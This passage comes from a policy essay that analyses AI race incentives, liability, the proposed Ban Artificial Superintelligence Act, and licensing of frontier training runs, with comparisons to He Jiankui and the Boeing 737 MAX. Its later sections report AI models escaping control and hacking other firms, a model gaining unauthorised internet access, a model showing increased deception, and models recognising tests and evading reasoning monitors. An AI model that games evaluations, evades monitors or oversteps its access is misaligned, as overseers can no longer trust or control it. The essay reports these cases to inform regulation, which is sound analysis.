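Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity between teams. In the older model, a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress can make restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival responds. One reason for the difference is that teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so they cannot respond to cheating. A regulator might do best to tell developers whether their rivals are obeying the rules, but not how close those rivals are to winning.

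### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. The table shows the results when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way.

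| Chance that a developer taking no precautions has a disaster | Best for the group | What developers do without incentives | Effect of punishment | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | Not needed | Not needed |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Reduces unsafe development | Can reduce it if they add more speed than they cost |
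| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Can suppress useful innovation if it is cheap and strong | Leave innovation alone |

In this model, a safe developer punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but loses some of its own speed in doing so. If punishment stops the rival completely, it favours safety throughout the middle range, even if the punisher has to stop too. Rewards speed up other safe developers. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

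The results barely change if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose their earnings for that round, because the final prize is so large that only speed matters. This suggests that fines on a developer's current income may be a weak deterrent. Orders that interrupt a training run may work better because they slow the developer down.

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this significantly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing innovation where risk is low. California similarly fines developers that break their own safety frameworks.

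These models fit catastrophic harm less well than ordinary accidents, because in them the disaster falls mainly on the developer that took the risk. An earlier study, *To regulate or not* (2019), found little difference when safe rivals also lost their gains, but human extinction would destroy far more than anyone's gains from the race. For a risk like that, it may be acceptable to suppress some useful innovation.

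### How well Tan's assumptions hold

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Suppose the rival is five months behind and spends that time on safety research. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is unsafe shrinks exponentially with research time. If it takes 24 months to reduce that chance to 10 percent, five more months reduce it to about 6 percent. The follower's expected loss then falls from $1 trillion to about $620 billion. Deploying first still costs $640 billion on average, so the leader does better by waiting.

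*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a front-runner may choose to pause while a weaker rival, seeing a chance to overtake, races. In that case, a penalty on the front-runner would achieve little.

Tan argues that D still cancels with more than two players, since everyone would suffer the same catastrophe. But the liability would have to grow with the number of players. By the reasoning behind the 2D rule, five players would need a liability of 5D. The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful, because several companies currently sell frontier models. The assumption could become more accurate if one developer's AI began improving itself much faster than its rivals' systems.

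A catastrophe costs much less to a company that counts only its own money. For the developer with $200 billion in assets, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe costs at most $20 billion on average. In the example, it would expect to make $340 billion by deploying, even without a rival. The suicide region therefore describes governments, or executives who fear for their own lives, better than it describes shareholders. As with any fine, the liability deters only up to the amount a court can collect.

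### Rules that bind every rival

A penalty on one developer makes deploying first less profitable, but that developer still expects its rival to deploy if it waits. If a rule stops the rival too, waiting means that nobody deploys. In the payoff table, that outcome is worth zero, while deploying first costs $640 billion on average. A government that trusted the rule would therefore hold back without any penalty.

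The developer would not have to trust the rule completely. If there is a probability q that the rival deploys anyway, waiting costs q × $1 trillion on average. With D at $10 trillion, waiting is better as long as q is below 64 percent. With D at $20 trillion, the limit rises to 82 percent. The fear of catastrophe therefore encourages restraint unless the rival is certain to deploy. A penalty can also help. With D at $10 trillion, a $100 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would raise the limit from 64 to 74 percent.

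Deterring a company that counts only its own losses would still require a penalty, but a smaller one. In the example at the start of this section, a rule that stopped the rival's run would protect the developer's $60 billion of existing business, so the necessary fine would fall back from just over $200 billion to just over $80 billion.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares rules for three companies during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan assumes that racing through this period takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on research for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Requiring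 every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, leaves the risk at 53.6 percent. These percentages depend on the assumed starting risk, but they illustrate why a rule has to limit the activity in which developers compete. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

For a common rule to work, each developer also has to believe that the others are obeying it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop, and imperfect monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the other to stop first. Inspections can therefore deter a developer both by making punishment more likely and by giving it less reason to fear that a rival is cheating.

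## Outright bans

A ban applies to every developer in a government's jurisdiction, so none of them has to hold back while the others continue. It can also let officials act before any harm occurs. How well it does either depends on what it forbids. Lawmakers can ban an outcome, such as superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work); a trait that makes a model dangerous, such as skill at designing weapons; or training runs above a certain size.

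| What the ban names | What a prosecutor must prove | Earliest time to prove it | Who may fall under it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | That the model surpasses people in general, or could cause a catastrophe | After training, and perhaps only after the catastrophe | Almost nobody if courts read the words narrowly, and most frontier developers if they read them broadly |
| A trait | That the model has the trait | Once there is a version to test, which may be partway through training | Developers of useful models with the same trait, and researchers who study it |
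| An amount of computation | That the run passed the limit | When the run passes it, or sooner if the ban covers attempts | Developers of large but harmless models |

To prove that a model is superintelligent, a prosecutor would have to establish which tasks count and whom the model has to outperform. A model might do better than most adults at most written work and still do worse than specialists in their own fields. Proving that a model could destroy humanity would be even harder, because nobody can run a test that would settle the question. Experts would disagree, and a jury with reasonable doubt would have to acquit.

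Traits are easier to test for, but the tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models have a forbidden trait and a test gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. On average, it flags 1.9 of the models that have the trait and 4.9 of those that don't, so a flagged model has only a 28 percent chance of having the trait. If a second, independent test also flagged the model, that chance would rise to 88 percent, which may still fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two tests of the same model are rarely independent, though, because the same quirk can cause errors in both.

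The evidence that a developer has broken a limit on computation is mostly chip logs, electricity bills and invoices. The illustrative 100-day run from the first section passes 10^25 FLOP on its 29th day. A prosecutor with access to the logs could prove the offence that day, without having to show what the model can do.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It uses all three kinds of definition. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the permanent ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system capable of devising and executing a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

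The bill also forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and any one of them makes a system illegal, according to Del Schlangen (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

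The bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for a company's internal use. It therefore covers unreleased models, which product liability would miss, as well as investors and anyone who keeps a copy of the weights.

The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, released in 2023. But developers can now get much more out of the same amount of computation. The EU AI Act uses the same figure, but only to decide which models face extra safety duties.

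The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies often benefit from a weak regulator, but under this condition they would want Congress to fund the department quickly. A president or Congress that wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which is a form of licensing.

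Violations of Sanders's proposed ban could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A court could also dissolve a company that broke the law, Ganglani (2026) writes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar called dissolution the "corporate death penalty" and compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

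Dissolution may be a weaker threat than it sounds. In an ordinary dissolution, a company pays its debts and distributes the rest to its shareholders. Under those rules, the owners of the illustrative developer with $200 billion in assets could keep much of their money, and a buyer could take over the data centres and hire the staff. Even if the state confiscated everything, the threat would equal a $200 billion fine, which deters the $40 billion run only if the chance of punishment is above 20 percent. Prison is therefore the more important penalty, because executives cannot pass it on to others.

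### Models that already have the forbidden traits

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on its list of forbidden traits.

It is less clear whether current models "greatly accelerate" research. In November, METR estimated that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. A court might not consider a doubling to be great acceleration, but as Schlangen points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

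The objection is a persuasive reading of the text. A university that had downloaded an open model that is good at finding security flaws could possess an illegal system. So could a safety researcher who had trained a small model to deceive people to study how deception arises. The trait of modifying one's own functions is just as broad. Ganglani notes that even automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries many training settings and keeps the best, is a weak form of self-improvement.

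Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably don't want to criminalise all of this. They could set a measurable threshold for each trait, for example by forbidding a model that can carry out a specified research project without human help. Vague wording may also fail in court. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges could not consistently decide which crimes it covered. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness, although the list of traits makes it more definite.

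Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Anyone who starts a frontier training run knows that the new model may be better at AI research than the last one, so with a list this broad, almost every such run could look reckless.

A law that required intent would not cover the developers it is most important to stop, those who don't want a dangerous model but accept a serious chance of producing one. The problem comes from applying a recklessness standard to an ill-defined trait, and a compute limit set in FLOP would largely solve it.

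The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. Shortening the present bill would not be enough to produce one, because, according to Schlangen, it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

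### Lost benefits and the case for stopping

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, said the Sanders-Casar ban would sacrifice tangible benefits for Americans and give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks. It was responding to the announcement in early September, before the sponsors introduced the bill, but the same criticism could be made of the bill itself.

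Whether a ban is worth the lost benefits depends mainly on how dangerous the forbidden runs are. Suppose each run would be worth $40 billion to its developer and $160 billion to everyone else, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The ban then prevents more harm than it causes if the average run it stops has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe. Some people who work on these systems think the danger is far greater. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But the average includes every run above the limit, and many runs just over 10^25 FLOP are probably much safer than the largest ones.

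Others share ITIF's separate complaint about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause would take effect whether or not any had been reached.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders and Casar argue that developers have already shown they cannot control what they build. They cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies, and say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one such breach. These incidents are good evidence that companies monitor their models poorly, but weaker evidence that only a ban would help,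 since better containment or outside inspectors might have prevented them.

The sponsors also quote the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. If each company would stop under some conditions, a law could apply those conditions to everyone, so no company would have to fear that its rivals would ignore their promises. However, the companies promised to stop at a point each would identify for itself, whereas the bill would start the pause on the day it became law.

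Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Others who share the sponsors' worries did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

### Working up to the legal line

Katalina Hernández argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that a company can fully comply with a ban and still do most of what lawmakers wanted to prevent. She is responding to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

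This is only partly true of the Sanders-Casar definition, which covers systems *able* to destroy humanity. A prosecutor could in principle bring a case before a system had killed anyone, but a jury might not be convinced of that ability without a real attempt at destruction.

Hernández also worries about how companies would behave before anyone reached that point. She compares a ban on AGI to tax law, where multinational companies avoid as much tax as they can without crossing into illegal evasion. Their audited accounts prove that they have obeyed the law, yet they still do perhaps 80 percent of what it was supposed to stop. She expects the same from AI developers if the penalties are only fines. The EU AI Act already bans some practices, such as social scoring, by forbidding companies to sell or use the systems, but a company can still build them internally. The highest fine under the act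 is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Europe is fairly typical in banning particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. These jurisdictions prohibit uses of a system nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities. The paper concludes that enforcement of these rules begins only after harm occurs.

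A writer who uses the name TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, since courts use them all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She adds that many ordinary crimes carry prison sentences, which give people a strong reason to avoid anything that might count as a crime.

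That last point supports TsviBT's argument more than hers. Because the Sanders-Casar bill carries prison sentences, its vagueness might keep executives further from danger than a precise rule would. The drawback is again that an overconfident developer would decide the law did not apply to its model.

Hernández wants precise limits on AI systems' traits instead, with strict liability for crossing them. Her tentative examples are a system's abilities to copy itself, acquire resources and deceive people systematically. She expects politicians to choose a limit on computation because computation is easy to measure, and she expects company lawyers to find ways around that limit.

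Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These examples support a limit on computation better than a limit on traits, because inspectors can measure mass and range before anyone uses a weapon, just as they can measure FLOP in advance. The examples are also less like bans than she suggests. Eight kilograms is the amount of plutonium whose disappearance international inspectors aim to detect, and the missile figures come from an informal arrangement on exports.

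Staying just under a legal limit is also not always harmful. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under a limit of 10^25 does the public no harm if runs of that size are safe, whereas a company that legally avoids tax deprives the state of revenue. Lawmakers can therefore tolerate a good deal of avoidance if they set the limit well below the level at which runs become dangerous, and lower it as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Setting the limit that low does, however, stop more harmless runs.

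### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The case of the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, who broke a ban on a different technology, shows what punishment can and cannot achieve. While working at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, he used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter the CCR5 gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in late 2018. China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to edit embryos for reproduction since 2003, but breaking that rule was not in itself a crime.

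Journalists revealed the experiment before any regulator discovered it. On November 25, 2018, MIT Technology Review reported on documents that He's team had posted in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press published its own report within hours, He released videos about the twins, and on November 28 he defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello told He that he disapproved but did not make the pregnancy public.

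In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law had no offence of editing embryos, and found that they had forged ethical approval documents. By then a third child had been born from the experiment.

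China closed the gap in March 2021, when its criminal law made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing. By late 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child. The threat of prison may be part of the reason, but so may the almost universal condemnation by other scientists and the lack of any large profit in the work. Some interest remains. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up working on embryo editing, had looked for places that allow it, including the United Arab Emirates.

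An AI developer would be easier to catch than He because a frontier training run needs far more people and equipment than his work did. But He wanted recognition and told the world himself, whereas a developer that wanted a powerful model for its own use could stay silent. The three births that violated the ban affected three children and their families, and the authorities still had time to strengthen the law. If a model were capable of causing a catastrophe, a single violation might cause one before the authorities could respond.

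### What enforcement requires and how it fails

To enforce a ban, officials need a definition that a court can apply, a way to learn about a forbidden training run while it is in progress, and the legal power to stop it at once. The definition comes first because it determines what officials should look for. If the ban covers runs above a set number of FLOP, they can look for large clusters of chips and check the logs. If it covers superintelligence instead, an inspector might find a run in progress and still be unable to tell whether it was illegal.

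Secrecy would also make a ban hard to enforce. He Jiankui's team forged its approvals, and a developer could disguise a forbidden run as several smaller ones or as routine work on an existing product. Inspectors would need records from the chips, since the company's own description would be weak evidence. They would also need witnesses, but employees who had already taken part might stay silent for fear of the long prison sentences in the Sanders-Casar bill unless prosecutors offered them immunity.

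A developer might also move abroad. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI in their survey were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models. A company that left the United States to escape a ban could therefore choose among many places with weaker rules. The Sanders-Casar ban on funding might discourage American investors from backing the company abroad, but stopping the training run would require the host country's cooperation.

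Some foreign lawmakers also want bans. The British law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter of a UK ban who described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

The hardest failure to avoid is proving a violation too late. If a ban covers models with a certain trait, nobody can show that a model has the trait until there is a model to test. Lawmakers could shorten the delay by requiring tests during training. In the illustrative run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a test after every 10^25 FLOP would fall on about days 29, 58 and 86, and a bad result could stop the run before it finished. But the partly trained model would already exist, and someone could have copied it.

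Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools, training it a little further or letting it work longer on each problem. A model that passed every test when it was finished could therefore acquire a forbidden trait and become illegal six months later, without another large training run for officials to notice. A ban on possession would make it a crime to keep such a model, but only after someone had discovered what it could do.

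## Licensing before training

A government may think some frontier training runs are safe enough to allow but be unable to say in advance which ones. Licensing lets it decide case by case, using evidence the developer has to supply.

### From application to revocation

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take three American agencies as models. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a new drug from laboratory research through human trials to sale, and monitors it afterwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Each agency can approve an early step without approving the later ones.

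*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that acquiring hardware, training a model and deploying it could each require a licence. For example, Microsoft might need one for a data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Only the training licence directly targets dangerous training runs.

Suppose every training run above 10^25 FLOP needs a licence. A developer planning the illustrative run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP has to apply. The application describes the chips, data centre, training method and security, and includes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is safe enough. Because the model does not exist yet, the developer cannot test it, but can test smaller models trained in the same way and argue that the larger one will not be much more dangerous. The developer can also argue that the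 model could do no harm during training, whatever its abilities, because the data centre has no internet connection and very few people can access the weights. This containment argument is easier to check because an official can inspect the network instead of guessing what a future model will be able to do.

The regulator then runs its own tests on the smaller models and tries to break the containment. It can approve the run, refuse it or approve only part of it. An approval comes with conditions, such as a maximum number of FLOP, a rule against connecting the model to the internet, and pauses during which the developer must test the partly trained model. Smith would require tests at regular intervals during training, protection of the weights against thieves and insiders, and monitoring after release.

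During the training run, inspectors compare the chip logs with the approved plan. If a test goes badly or the developer breaks a condition, the regulator suspends the licence and the developer has to stop training. The regulator doesn't have to prove an offence first, so it can act much faster than a prosecutor. If the developer cannot fix the problem, the regulator revokes the licence. The regulator should also specify in the revocation order what happens to the partly trained weights, because otherwise the developer keeps a model that the regulator considered too dangerous to finish.

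### Approving a dangerous run and refusing a safe one

A regulator can approve a training run that turns out to be catastrophic or refuse one that would have been harmless. Who has the burden of proof largely determines which mistake is more common.

Suppose the regulator considers 100 runs, of which 5 would cause a catastrophe and 95 are safe. On the evidence, 60 percent of the safe runs look safe, 5 percent look dangerous and 35 percent are unclear. Of the catastrophic runs, 2 percent look safe, 40 percent look dangerous and 58 percent are unclear.

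| Rule | Catastrophic runs that go ahead | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the run is safe | 0.1 | 38 |
| The regulator must show that the run is dangerous | 3 | About 5 |

Both rules use the same evidence and differ only in how they treat unclear runs. If a run is worth $200 billion in total and a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, as in the previous section, putting the burden of proof on the developer gives up about $6.7 trillion in benefits to avoid $290 trillion of harm. This rule is better as long as more than about 1 run in 830 would cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower should prefer to put the burden on the regulator.

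The 38 refusals are also less harmful than they seem, because a developer can improve its plan and apply again. Better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed a federal testing programme partly to give Congress data to guide its oversight.

Officials may not weigh the mistakes this way. Everyone would know who had approved a run that led to disaster, but nobody would learn that a refused run would have been harmless, so regulators have a reason to refuse too often. Developers, and politicians worried about foreign rivals, would press them to approve, and it is hard to say which influence would be stronger.

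### What the proposals of 2026 would stop

Most American proposals of 2026 would control what happens to a model after training. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead require a company to get a charter before building advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model or run | At which stage | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | None: the developer needs approval |
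| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Before internal use or release | The model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous; for an emergency order, it poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Deployment | The model is dangerous, with no binding federal standard to judge it by |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
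| Dario Amodei's November plan | The government | Training | The training is risky; developers would have to assess the risks |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, but only after training the model, and perhaps after its own staff have used the model for months.

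The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so CAISI could presumably cap the size of training runs, although developers would not have to ask permission for each one. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

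Most of the draft would take 18 months to come into effect. By then, even at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, developers could train an equally capable model with about a fifth of the computation. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes these as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would therefore have to show danger before it could stop a model during the first 18 months.

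Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has gone through several versions. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes one in which CAISI would define acceptable risk and a state or federal attorney general could go to court over a product that a verifier found too dangerous. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. That version licensed only the independent organisations that would check developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it, called it "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

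Anthropic's draft bill would require the most proof before the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to act. No other department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

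This standard would be almost impossible to meet before a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. It might be hard to meet even after an accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had evaded OpenAI's control, but a judge would still have had to find that they were about to kill or injure dozens of people or do enormous damage.

A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed giving the government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A fixed wait would be easier to enforce than a standard based on danger, since officials would only have to check dates and records of use. Of the five designs,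 Amodei's is the clearest about stopping a training run, though he opposes a general pause.

The government already blocks some models without any such law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models, reportedly finished in August, is "voluntary" in name only. Over the summer, the government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico described as a whirlwind series of phone calls. A statute could add a published standard, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal, which would protect developers and the public from arbitrary decisions to refuse or approve a model.

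### Models that recognise tests

Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was at an early stage and that even leading developers discovered new abilities in their models after releasing them. Regulators now also have to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). But OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A regulator could not tell from these results alone how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

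Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Ten independent tests that each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a dangerous model would together expose it 97 percent of the time, but none would expose a model that recognised all ten as tests and behaved well. A regulator could make the tests more like real work or examine the model's internal computations, but it would not be certain that either had worked. It would therefore be safer to approve a run only if the containment would hold against a model that behaves well only during tests.

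### Danger during training

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess.

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that frontier training now has no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

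A training licence would have covered this incident, unlike a licence to release models. Inspectors could have checked the network before the run began, and regulators could have required the precautions that OpenAI adopted afterwards as conditions of the licence. In September, OpenAI itself decided when to stop training and when to resume it. No regulator could order a halt in 35 seconds, so the licence would have to oblige the developer to stop at the first sign of trouble and leave officials to decide when training could resume.

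OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

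This is evidence that a company will sometimes delay a product because of its own tests. But the check stopped a release after training, too late to prevent any danger from the training itself. OpenAI had also set the standard that the model failed, so it could have lowered the standard instead. A company under commercial pressure would find it harder to lower a regulator's standard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

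American airliners have an excellent safety record under FAA licensing, but even an experienced regulator can approve a dangerous design, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

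The FAA delegates much of its review to the manufacturer's own employees, who check the company's work on the agency's behalf. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. But delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing to point out what mattered. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency was relying on an outdated description of MCAS when it agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

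The US House transportation committee found in an investigation published in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

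The FAA was also slow to suspend its approval. After the first crash, it estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so.

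An AI regulator would know far less about its subject than the FAA knows about aircraft, so it would face even more pressure to delegate. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent verification organisations. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. These evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees but, like the auditors under the White House accord, might want the developer to hire them again. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, would not have that problem. They would still depend on the developer for information, so the law should punish developers for withholding it.

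The 737 MAX also suggests a condition for AI licences. If a developer changes the training method, data or containment in a way that could affect safety, the approval should lapse until the regulator has reviewed the change.

### Developers who never apply

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing cannot work because malicious developers will train without a licence. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology), written when GPT-4 was among the best models, they say governments would have to monitor data centres, and that this surveillance would have to become increasingly draconian as costs fell. They cite Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which took 384 GPUs and 60 days to train, at a cost they put below $1 million. They conclude that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

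Training Falcon took roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the 10^25 threshold. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, developers could use Falcon's amount of computation to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today in between 11 months and a little over three years. So "a few years" seems about right, and could be optimistic.

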